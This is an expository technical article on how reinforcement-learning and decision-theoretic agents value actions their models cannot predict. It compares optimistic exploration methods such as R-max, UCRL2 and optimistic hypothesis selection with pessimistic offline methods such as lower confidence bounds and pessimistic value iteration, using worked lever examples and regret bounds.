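# Optimism versus pessimism about actions outside an agent's learned model

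## What it means for an action to lie outside a model

In the theory of artificial agents, optimism and pessimism are two ways of valuing an action whose consequences an agent cannot reliably predict. Before acting, the agent uses a world model to predict what would follow from its actions. Sometimes the model gives no basis for predicting what an available action would do, or even implies that the agent will not take it. An optimistic agent values that action at or near the best outcome consistent with what it knows, and so tends to try it. A pessimistic agent values it at or near the worst such outcome, and so avoids it. The problem arises both in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and in decision theory, the study of rational choice.

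### Choosing by value

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop. An agent observes a state (a robot's sensor readings, say, or a patient's vital signs), takes an action, receives a reward, which is a single number, and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. Since an action can pay little now and a great deal later, the next reward alone is a poor guide. The agent needs the action value, which is the total future reward it should expect after taking an action and then following a stated policy:

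$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

E is the expected value, π is the policy, s is the state, a is the action, and r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

The agent then takes the action with the highest of these values. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, write this step as "arg max", which means finding the action that maximizes some function. The step compares the values of all the available actions, so every action needs a value. If a programmer removes an action from the list, the agent behaves as if that action had a lower value than all the others.

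In online learning, an agent collects its data by acting as it learns. In offline learning, it receives a fixed dataset produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy, and must choose its own policy before it can try any actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that offline learning is appealing because when patients or students are part of the environment, an online learner's early experiments affect real people, whereas a hospital can log its normal operations without changing any decisions. But the log covers only some situations and actions, which make up its support. An action on which the agent has little or no data is unsupported, and its predicted value is a guess.

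An action's default value is the number an algorithm gives it when the model supplies none that can be trusted. An algorithm has a default even if nobody chose one. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved a theorem that shows this for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of action values and adjusts them from observed transitions. In a world with finitely many states and actions, a table trained on a fixed batch of data converges to the correct values for an altered world. Transitions in the altered world follow the observed frequencies wherever there are data. Any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value in the table. So if all rewards are positive, filling the table with zeros at the start makes the learner pessimistic about missing actions, while filling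 it with large numbers makes it optimistic.

### Three levers

Suppose an agent faces three levers. Each pull gives a reward between 0 and 1, pulls are independent, and each lever's true average reward never changes. There is only one state, so the agent can compare the levers by their average reward per pull. The record contains 100 pulls of lever A, with a mean reward of 0.6, and 4 pulls of lever B, with a mean of 0.75. Nobody has ever pulled lever C.

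An agent that compares only the means chooses B, which has four observations, over a lever with a hundred. Jiang and Xie use a problem like this to show how a poor option with few samples can look best by luck, and little luck is needed here. If each pull of B returns either 0 or 1, a mean of 0.75 is three 1s in four pulls, and a lever that returns 1 only half the time will do at least that well about 31% of the time.

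A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a width for the possible error in a mean:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2n}}$$

In this formula n is the number of pulls and d is the chance of being wrong that we accept. With d = 0.05, if someone repeated the n pulls many times, the observed mean would land within this distance of the lever's true average in at least 95% of the runs, whatever that average is. For A the width is 0.14, which puts the true average between 0.46 and 0.74. For B it is 0.68, so the range starts at 0.07 and is cut off at 1, the largest possible reward. The formula gives no finite width for C, whose average could be anything from 0 to 1.

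Four pulls of B have ruled out only the bottom 7% of the scale, so on this measure B, the lever with the best mean, is almost as unknown as C, which has never been pulled. Whether an action lies inside or outside the data is often a matter of degree. The width also shrinks slowly, because halving it takes four times as many pulls.

### Four ways of lying outside

Lever C shows the simplest case, in which the agent has no data. Its cell in a table of values is blank or holds whatever the programmer put there, and anyone who checks the pull count can see that the lever has never been pulled.

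Few practical agents keep a table, however. When there are too many states to list, a neural network computes action values from a description of the state and the action, and it returns a number for any input. Suppose the description includes each lever's length, B is longer than A, and C is longer still. The network may extend the trend and put C at 0.9, with no blank cell to show that C is missing from the data. *For SALE* (2023), a paper on how such networks represent states and actions, calls the value of a pair missing from the dataset "effectively a guess". Fujimoto and colleagues named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They traced it to missing data and also to the biased estimate that a finite sample gives of where actions lead. A third cause is that training gives most weight to the situations most common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy will meet.

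Extrapolated values can be too high or too low, but choosing the maximum favours overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens in Q-learning. To update the value of an action, the algorithm uses the highest value available in the next state. If that value is an overestimate for an action absent from the dataset, the update copies the excess into the earlier state, and further updates carry it back from there. Fujimoto and colleagues saw the consequences in a simulated hopping robot. They gave a learner a million transitions recorded from a trained expert and did not let it act for itself. The learner soon selected actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed at the task.

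A model can also leave some of its probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this in AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs an enormous class of computer programs as hypotheses about its environment. Some of those programs eventually stop producing predictions, and AIXI has to keep them because no algorithm can identify them all beforehand. In one example, the next symbol can be 0 or 1, and a hypothesis gives each a probability of one quarter, leaving half unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter call the missing amount the semimeasure loss, which is the probability of the history so far minus the summed probabilities of that history extended by each possible next symbol. If an action leads to such a point, half of its expected value depends on an outcome that the hypothesis does not describe. *Death and Suicide in Universal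 Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing half as the agent's chance of dying, which amounts to a permanent reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance, which can give the same action a different value.

In the last case, the agent's world model includes the agent, and from it the agent can work out that it will pull A. The probability that it pulls C is then zero. To value C in the usual way, the agent needs the probability of each reward given that it pulls C, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of pulling C. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the result is 0/0. It would be 0/0 even if the agent had pulled C a thousand times the week before, because the problem doesn't come from poor evidence about the levers. The agent is still able to pull C, but doing so is impossible under its model. An agent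 that works with proofs instead of probabilities has a related difficulty, since anything follows from a false premise.

### What to put in the gap

Four defaults recur in the literature: assuming the best case, assuming the worst case, averaging over a prior (a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data), and excluding the action. The table applies them to the levers. The average assumes that each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1 and that, before any pulls, every true average reward from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Exclusion here means ignoring any lever with fewer than ten pulls, an arbitrary threshold.

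| Default | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | B or C |
| Worst case | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0 | A |
| Average under a uniform prior | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 | B |
| Exclusion | 0.60 | out | out | A |

Online learners often use the upper ends of such ranges and offline learners the lower ends. Both practices resemble older rules in decision theory. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin examined which properties distinguish rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. These included versions of the worst-case rule (maximin), the best-case rule (maximax), and the principle of insufficient reason, which gives all possibilities equal weight. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best-case and worst-case rules for situations where evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. His rule,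 discussed in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), puts some weight on the best case and the rest on the worst. With the ranges above, the agent pulls A if the weight on the best case is below about 0.6, and B if it is higher. C is never the sole best choice, but it ties with B when all the weight is on the best case.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that such rules have any proper use. He thinks a minimally rational agent can always assign probabilities, and that the rules for deciding without them are all terrible. That favours averaging, which gives C a value without special treatment. But C has never been pulled, so its value comes entirely from the prior. The uniform prior gives C 0.5, which puts it behind A. An agent that expects levers of this make to yield 0.7 on average would put C ahead of A on the same record.

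Excluding actions outside the model seems to avoid the question of how to value them. In the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, a second network trained to imitate the dataset suggests actions, and the agent adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Someone still has to decide how closely an action must resemble the data. If the threshold were four pulls instead of ten, the agent would consider B again and choose it.

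How the data were collected also affects whether optimism or pessimism works better. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) contrasts two kinds of dataset. Pessimism does better when the behaviour policy often chose good options, but optimism may have the advantage when it seldom did, because the good options are then the uncertain ones. The same pull counts can come from either kind of 
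behaviour. If whoever pulled A a hundred times did so because they knew the levers, their neglect of B and C is evidence against those two levers, but it isn't if they pulled A out of habit.

### Unknown odds and known risks

Pessimism is different from a dislike of gambling, as two machines can illustrate. One pays 1 or 0 with equal probability on every pull, and the agent knows this. The other has a hidden switch that makes it either always pay 1 or always pay 0, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. An agent that merely dislikes gambling has the same reason to avoid both, because the odds on a single pull are identical, but only the second machine leaves the agent ignorant of how it works.

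Researchers call the chance in the first machine *aleatoric* uncertainty and the ignorance about the second machine *epistemic* uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, as the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, but not aleatoric uncertainty. The error width for the levers measures only epistemic uncertainty, so after 100 pulls it is the same for a lever that always pays 0.6 as for one that pays 1 on six pulls in ten and nothing on the rest.

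*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates aversion to chance from aversion to ignorance by where a utility function enters the calculation. Under this function, each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. Applying it to each possible reward makes the agent averse to chance. An agent averse only to ignorance calculates the expected reward under each model it thinks possible, applies the function to those expectations, and then averages the results over the models. With a square root as the function, the first calculation gives both machines 0.5, while the second gives 0.71 for the machine with known odds and 0.5 for the machine with the hidden switch.

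Some designers want an agent to be cautious both about actions missing from its data and about actions whose outcomes vary by chance. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, propose a single rule for both and illustrate it with a one-step problem in which each action is a number. They trained an ensemble of neural networks on the same data, so that disagreement among the networks would indicate a lack of data. Averaging the networks' predictions made action 1 look best, although it lay outside the data. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 had the highest expected value. They then scored each action by the mean of its worst tenth of predicted outcomes. This ruled out action 1, where the networks disagreed, but also 0.4, where outcomes varied widely by chance, and −0.35 scored highest. That may be the right result for the safety-critical uses they have in mind, but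 a designer who cares only about average reward would have wanted 0.4, which was ruled out for a reason unrelated to missing data.

All of these rules assign values before the agent has the evidence to justify them, and any of them can be badly wrong. Suppose lever C pays 0.9 on average but a pessimistic agent has valued it at 0, or it pays 0.1 on average but an optimistic agent has valued it at 1. Both errors are the same size. What would correct the agent in each case?

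## Online learners that assume unknown actions are good

In both cases, the agent can correct its estimate only by pulling lever C. An optimistic agent that values C at 1 will pull it, collect rewards around 0.1, and lower its estimate. A pessimistic agent that values C at 0 keeps pulling A, which gives it no information about C. Everything it observes agrees with its model, so it can lose 0.3 per pull for as long as it runs.

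Control theorists studied this problem in the 1970s. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly fits a model to its own data and then acts as if that model were true. Its predictions about the actions it keeps taking become accurate, but its predictions about other actions can stay wrong. It may therefore settle on a policy that is optimal in its model but not in the real environment. In 1982 Kumar and Becker proposed biasing the fit towards models in which the agent could earn more reward. The bias has to fade as data accumulate, but slowly enough to keep the agent exploring. Researchers now call the general approach optimism in the face of uncertainty.

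### Several rounds with the levers

A simple optimistic rule is to pull the lever with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the observed mean plus the error width. With the same widths as before, A's bound is 0.74, while B's (1.43 before the cut-off) and C's are both 1. Suppose the agent breaks ties by choosing the lever with fewer pulls. For simplicity, assume that from now on A always gives a reward of exactly 0.6, B 0.5 and C 0.1. The table shows when the agent switches levers.

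| Pulls of A, B, C so far | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C | Next lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 4, 0 | 0.736 | 1 | 1 | C |
| 100, 4, 3 | 0.736 | 1 | 0.884 | B |
| 100, 18, 3 | 0.736 | 0.876 | 0.884 | C |
| 100, 18, 4 | 0.736 | 0.876 | 0.779 | B |
| 100, 31, 4 | 0.736 | 0.776 | 0.779 | C |
| 100, 31, 5 | 0.736 | 0.776 | 0.707 | B |
| 100, 42, 5 | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.707 | A |

The agent needs only five pulls to rank C below A, but it needs 38 for B, because B's reward is almost as high as A's and only a narrow error width can separate them. Compared with pulling A throughout, the agent has given up 2.5 units of reward on C and 3.8 on B, even though B is the better of the two. It will still go back to B occasionally, since every pull of A narrows A's error width and so lowers A's bound.

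If C's reward had been 0.9, its bound could never have dropped below 0.9. The bounds for A and B would have, and the agent would eventually have used nearly all its pulls on C.

Real rewards vary, and a 5% chance of error on each interval adds up over many rounds, so practical versions of the rule let d shrink with time. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) give the typical result for such rules in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. The number of pulls spent on an inferior lever grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and is larger when the gap to the best lever is smaller.

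Optimism is different from curiosity. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) compares an option whose return lies between 0 and 0.3 with one whose return lies between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty picks the first because its range is wider. An optimist picks the second because even its worst case is better than the first option's best case. If a third option has a range of 0.2 to 0.85, the optimist picks that for its higher best case, although its midpoint is well below the second option's midpoint of 0.75.

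### R-max

Pulling a lever doesn't change the agent's situation, but actions in most problems do. An untried action may be several steps away, and the agent may have to take low-reward actions to reach it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) devised the R-max algorithm for games against an opponent, but it also covers the case of an agent acting alone.

1. The agent starts with a list of the N real states and the k actions, and adds one imaginary state. Every action in the imaginary state pays R_max, the largest possible reward, and leads back to the same state.
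2. It marks every pair of a real state and an action as unknown. In its model, taking an unknown action pays R_max and leads with certainty to the imaginary state, where the maximum reward continues forever.
3. It computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model and carries it out. T is roughly the time an optimal policy needs for its average reward to settle near its long-run level.
4. It records what happens. The first try of an action replaces the assumed reward with the observed one. After m tries the agent marks the pair as known, replaces the jump to the imaginary state with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

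R-max assumes that an action's immediate reward in a given state is fixed and that only the next state is random, so the agent learns the reward by trying the action once.

The agent has no separate exploring mode. It always follows the plan that is best in its model, and an unknown action three steps away can draw it through states that it knows to be poor. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that in any stretch of T steps this either earns close to the best possible reward or has a fair chance of reaching something unknown. Take the known parts of the model to be exactly right for the moment. Every reward in the model is at least as large as the corresponding real one, so the plan's average reward in the model, V_model, is at least as large as the best achievable in reality, V_best. The model and the world also agree on any path that avoids unknown pairs. They can differ only on the remaining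 paths, and there by at most R_max. If P is the probability that the plan reaches an unknown pair within T steps, then

$$V_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; V_{\text{model}} - R_{\max}P \;\ge\; V_{\text{best}} - R_{\max}P$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a plan that has less than a 10% chance of meeting anything unknown is therefore within 0.1 of the best. If the chance is higher, the agent learns at a reasonable rate. It tries unknown pairs at most Nkm times, because there are Nk pairs and each stays unknown for only m tries. The known parts of the model are only estimates, but a second lemma shows that small errors in them change a plan's value only slightly.

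The full theorem requires a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that number can still be very large. The proof sets m at about (4NTR_max/ε)³, where ε is the tolerated error. For ten states, T = 10, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion tries of each action in each state. Anyone running R-max has to choose a far smaller m, which the proof does not cover. Theory has since improved. For finite problems that restart after H steps, Steier gives the best possible rate as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, with S states and A actions. Halving ε multiplies that number by four, compared with eight for R-max's m.

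### UCRL2 and the diameter

R-max makes little use of partial knowledge. In its model, an action tried m − 1 times still leads to the imaginary state. UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues analyse, replaces this all-or-nothing threshold with error widths like those for the levers, applied to transition probabilities as well as rewards. From the set of plausible models these widths define, the agent picks the model and policy that together give the highest average reward. It keeps that policy until the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, then chooses again.

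Jaksch and colleagues measure the cost of learning by the regret, which is T times the best long-run average reward minus the reward collected in T steps. (T here is the whole running time.) With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}$$

Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. D is the diameter of the environment:

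$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\right]$$

D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. It appears in the bound because trying a poor action may take the agent to a bad region, and getting back can take up to D steps on average. With levers there is only one state, so a mistake wastes one pull.

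If some state has no way out, the diameter D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, because Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there are environments in which the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided that S, A, D and T are large enough.

The upper bound is loose even when D is modest. With ten states, three actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds T, the largest possible regret, for about the first 3.5 billion steps. The looseness comes partly from worst-case analysis and partly from the algorithm itself. Mete and colleagues cite several papers that attribute UCRL2's excessive optimism to its overly wide confidence intervals and that narrow those intervals.

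### The most favourable hypothesis not yet refuted

R-max and UCRL2 depend on the agent revisiting the same states often enough to count what happens there. Sunehag and Hutter drop this requirement. They let an observation depend on everything that has happened so far, and they start the agent with a finite set of hypotheses about its environment. In the simplest version, one of the hypotheses is true and each is deterministic, meaning it predicts exactly what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions.

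The agent chooses the hypothesis under which it could earn the most reward and follows the policy that would earn it until an observation contradicts the hypothesis. It then discards every hypothesis that the observation contradicts and chooses again from the rest.

Let |M| be the number of hypotheses and γ the discount factor. At each step, compare the discounted reward the agent will go on to collect with the most it could collect from that point. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the shortfall exceeds ε on at most

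$$(|\mathcal{M}|-1)\,\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. With ten hypotheses, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 414 steps in the agent's whole life.

The proof uses a fixed horizon long enough that all reward beyond it is worth at most ε after discounting (44 steps in this example). If the agent's current hypothesis predicts everything within the horizon correctly, the agent earns exactly the reward it predicts over those steps. That hypothesis has the highest value of all those remaining, and the true one is among them, so the agent must be within ε of the optimum. The shortfall can be larger only if the current hypothesis makes a wrong prediction within the horizon. Each such failure permanently eliminates at least one hypothesis, and the true hypothesis never fails, so there are at most |M| − 1 failures.

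The bound is linear in the number of hypotheses, which can be enormous. If the environment shows the agent 20 unchanging binary features, there are about a million hypotheses, and the bound at the same γ and ε is 48 million steps. Sunehag and Hutter reduce it by building hypotheses out of laws, each of which predicts only part of an observation. This example needs 40 laws, two for each feature, and an observation that contradicts one law eliminates every hypothesis containing it, so the bound falls to 921 steps. When outcomes are random, one unlikely observation does not refute a hypothesis, so the agent drops a hypothesis once the history has become much less probable under it than under the best remaining one.

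They also give an example in which an optimistic agent and an averaging agent act differently. Six positions lie in a row, and the agent starts at the left end, where it gets a reward of 0 per step. The reward is −1 at each of the four middle positions, and at the right end it is +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other. With γ = 0.9, walking to the right end and staying there is worth 3.1 if the first hypothesis is true, so the optimistic agent makes the trip. An agent that gives the two hypotheses equal weight values the trip at −1.5, even if it plans to turn back on finding −1, so it stays at the left end and never learns which hypothesis is true. In *Optimistic AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter propose optimism to keep AIXI, the agent that averages over a vast class of programs, from stopping exploration too early in this way.

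Staying put may be reasonable, though. If the right end gives a reward of −1, the optimist loses 6.1 by going there and coming back, about twice what it gains in the good case. At even odds, the trip lowers the expected return of an agent that discounts this steeply. The theorem limits the number of steps on which the optimist is far from the best it can still do, but it doesn't guarantee that the gains from exploring outweigh the losses.

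### Optimism with neural networks

Searching a set of plausible models for the best one takes too much computation when the model is a large neural network. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) instead plan in a single average model and add a bonus to the reward wherever the model is uncertain. In many of their experiments, the bonus is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. They prove that with a large enough bonus, the planned total is at least as high as the true return, and that the regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes continuous dynamics of bounded complexity and a statistical model with reliable error bars, which is a smoother and better-behaved case than the experiments cover. In practice, the size of the bonus has to be tuned.

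The most concrete test used a remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position, with a sparse reward, which gives little guidance along the way. The optimistic learner mastered the manoeuvre in 20 trials on the real car. The same learner without the bonus succeeded in only one of five training attempts, and in the other four it learned to stay at the starting position. In simulation, the two did about equally well when the reward was dense, which makes sense because a dense reward already guides the agent.

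Mete and colleagues instead use Kumar and Becker's idea and need no estimate of uncertainty. They train the world model to fit the data and, with a small weight, to predict transitions that lead to higher reward. Adding this to DreamerV3, a standard agent that trains its policy inside a learned model, raised the mean score on a benchmark of 26 Atari games from 97% to 153% of the human level, after roughly two hours of play per game. The average is misleading because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of the gain in their own table of scores. In Krull the mean over ten runs doubled while the median fell. The optimistic version had the higher mean score in 14 of the 26 games and the lower in 11, with one tie. In one of their control tasks, making the weight on higher reward a thousand times larger than the one they chose ruined performance.

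The two papers support optimism where rewards are rare and an agent without optimism gets stuck. They give little reason to expect a large gain elsewhere.

### What the argument needs

All these guarantees depend on the optimistic value being high enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent knows R_max in advance. If R_max were set at 0.5 for the levers, an agent that already knew lever A gave a reward of 0.6 would never try C, even if C gave 0.9. They suggest raising R_max whenever a reward reaches it, but add that this would need a more rigorous justification. Sunehag and Hutter's agent has the same weakness if the true hypothesis is missing from its set, since every hypothesis in the set may then undervalue the best action.

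The agent must also be able to detect its errors. R-max requires it to recognise its current state and observe its reward. Suppose the display on lever C is stuck at 1 when the true reward is 0.1. Each pull then confirms the optimistic value, so the agent pulls C forever.

What an optimistic agent learns must also stay true. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) points out that the regret analysis of a recent optimistic method depends on the real system staying constant during learning. Jaksch and colleagues allow a limited number of changes by having UCRL2 discard its data and start again on a schedule. With these restarts, the regret bound grows with T to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2.

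Finally, the agent has to survive its mistakes. In an example from Hutter, which Sunehag and Hutter repeat, one action leads to the maximum reward forever and another to the minimum forever, with no indication of which is which. The optimist values both at the maximum and picks one. If it picks wrongly, the first bad reward removes the false hypothesis, as the proof requires, but the agent can no longer use what it has learned. The error bound still holds, even for an agent that destroys itself, because an agent that can no longer improve its situation is doing as well as it can.

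One way to limit this danger is to apply pessimism to safety and optimism to everything else. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent plans under a favourable model to reach informative states, but carries out only policies that are safe under every model still consistent with its data. If it ends up somewhere other than predicted, it learns about the system from the discrepancy. Sunehag and Hutter discuss a similar agent, which first rules out any action that would be disastrous under some hypothesis and then chooses optimistically among the rest. In Hutter's example, that rules out both actions, so the agent still has to take one that could be disastrous.

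## Offline learners that assume unsupported actions are bad

An offline learner can't correct an overvalued action by trying it. If its policy relies on such an action, the agent will go on taking it after deployment. Most offline methods therefore reverse the optimist's default and treat an action with little or no data as bad.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose ten levers each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the record holds four pulls of each. Each lever's observed mean is an unbiased estimate of its true average, 0.5, but the highest of the ten means will be 0.86 on average. The learner picks the lever with the highest mean, which is high only by luck. The same data determine both the errors in the estimates and the learner's choice, so the learner tends to pick a lever whose value it overestimates. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this spurious correlation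 in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. If someone picked a lever without looking at the record, the error in its estimate would average zero.

Uneven pull counts make the problem worse. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) imagine 1,000 levers. The first pays 1 on 99% of pulls, and each of the others pays 1 on 1% of pulls. The record contains 10,000 pulls of the first lever and one pull of each of the others. About ten of the others will have paid on their only pull, giving them a mean of 1, while the first lever's mean will be close to 0.99. A learner that picks the lever with the highest mean will therefore almost always pick one of those ten, and earn an average of 0.01 per pull instead of 0.99. More data on the first lever wouldn't help, because its mean would still be below 1.

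Neural networks add extrapolation error. In another experiment with the simulated hopping robot, Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect of learning from another agent's data. Two agents learned at the same time, using the same algorithm and stored transitions, but only one of them chose the actions that produced those transitions. The other did much worse in every trial. More varied data did not solve the problem. An agent trained on a million steps of deliberately noisy behaviour still had unstable value estimates and did worse than the agent that had collected the data.

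*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on several Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on data from a single policy scored below that policy. A version of Fujimoto and colleagues' method, which excludes unfamiliar actions, performed best.

### Ranking levers by their lower bounds

A simple remedy is to rank levers by their lower confidence bounds, the observed mean minus the error width. For the original three levers, the bounds are the worst-case values of 0.46 for A, 0.07 for B and 0 for C, so the agent pulls A.

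If the true averages all lie within their ranges, an agent that pulls A can miss out on at most 0.54 per pull, which happens if A's average is at the bottom of its range and B or C always yields 1. An agent that picks B for its high mean could miss out on 0.93, and an optimist that picks C could miss out on 1.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof of a more general guarantee, which they believe was already folklore. Let μ be a lever's true average, μ̂ its observed mean and b its error width. Let p be the lever with the highest lower bound, and compare it with any other lever i. If all the ranges hold, then

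$$\mu_p \;\ge\; \hat\mu_p - b_p \;\ge\; \hat\mu_i - b_i \;\ge\; \mu_i - 2b_i$$

The middle step holds because p has the highest lower bound, and the outer steps hold because the true averages are within their ranges. So the pessimist can fall short of lever i by at most twice lever i's own error width, however little anyone knows about the other levers. For an agent that picks the lever g with the highest mean, the same reasoning gives only

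$$\mu_g \;\ge\; \mu_i - b_i - b_g$$

This bound includes the error width of the lever the agent has picked, and picking the highest mean tends to select levers with large widths. Setting d at 0.00005 for each lever is enough for all 1,000 ranges in Buckman and colleagues' example to hold at once with 95% confidence. The first lever's width is then 0.023, so the pessimist is sure to come within 0.05 of it. A lever with one pull has a width of 2.3, more than the whole scale of rewards, so the agent that picks the highest mean has no guarantee.

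### Pessimistic value iteration

When actions lead to new states, uncertainty about a later action should also count against the earlier actions that lead to it. Jin and colleagues do this with pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that works backwards from the last step in problems with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

1. The algorithm gives every state after the last step a value of 0.
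2. For each state and action at step h, it uses the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.
3. It subtracts a penalty Γ that is at least as large as the likely error in this estimate. If the result is below 0 or above the most the agent could still earn, it cuts the result off at that limit.
4. In each state it selects the action with the highest result, takes that result as the value of the state, and moves back one step.

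Before the cut-off, the update is

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) \;=\; \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') \;-\; \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, P̂ the estimated probability of each next state s′, and V̂ the value the algorithm has already computed for that state. The penalty is the uncertainty bonus that online learners often add at this point, with its sign reversed. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a tabular version in which the penalty is proportional to 1/√n for an action with n observations. An action with no observations gets the same penalty as an action with one.

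Penalties on later actions also affect earlier choices. Suppose the three levers are in a room and the agent is outside. It can stay outside for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or enter, which gives no immediate reward, and pull one lever once. The pessimist values the room at 0.46, the lower bound of its best lever, so it stays outside. An agent that uses the mean estimates values the room at 0.75 and enters.

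Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalties are large enough everywhere, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

$$V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

V* is the value of the optimal policy π*, and the expectation is over the states and actions that π* would visit from the starting state s₁. The loss is therefore small whenever the data cover the optimal policy well, even if they cover nothing else.

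The proof divides the loss into errors along the optimal policy's path and overestimates along the learned policy's own path. (A further term, for failing to take the action with the highest estimate, can't add to the loss because the agent always takes that action.) Without a penalty, the overestimates on the learned policy's path can be large, because the learner used the same faulty estimates to choose that path. A large enough penalty removes all overestimates, so only the errors on the optimal path contribute to the loss.

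Covering one good policy is much less demanding than covering them all, which many earlier analyses required. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a ratio to measure this single-policy coverage:

$$C^{\pi} \;=\; \max_{s}\, \frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s,\pi(s))}$$

ρ(s) is the probability that the agent will meet state s, and μ(s, π(s)) is the share of the data in which the state is s and the action is the one π would take. If the agent will meet a state 20% of the time, but only 2% of the records show the policy's action there, the ratio for that state is 10. One part of the proof deals with states where, by chance, the dataset contains no example of the policy's action. In a one-step problem with S states and N records, they add at most 4SC^π/(9N) to the expected loss, which is 0.044 for ten states, a ratio of 10 and 1,000 records.

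The ratio is infinite for a policy that pulls lever C, because the data contain no pulls of C, so the analysis gives no guarantee relative to that policy. Another algorithm could do little about such gaps. Jin and colleagues prove that when rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, pessimistic value iteration is minimax optimal (no algorithm has a better worst case) up to factors that depend on the number of features and the number of steps. If the data cover the optimal policy, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

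### Overestimates and underestimates

Buckman and colleagues' analysis applies to any choice that someone makes by maximizing an estimate. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimated value. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. They prove that

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) \;+\; \max_x \Big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \Big)$$

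The minimum is small if at least one good option isn't badly underestimated. The maximum is the largest overestimate among all the options, so one bad estimate is enough to make it large. With 1,000 levers and estimates equal to the observed means, the minimum is about 0, the maximum is 0.99, and the actual loss is 0.98. If the learner uses lower bounds instead, no estimate is too high, and the minimum is 0.02.

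The argument for pessimism is that one overestimate can ruin the choice, whereas underestimates do harm only if they affect every good option. But the penalty subtracted from each estimate has to vary with its uncertainty. Subtracting the same constant from every estimate reduces the largest overestimate but increases the smallest underestimate by the same amount, and it leaves the choice unchanged.

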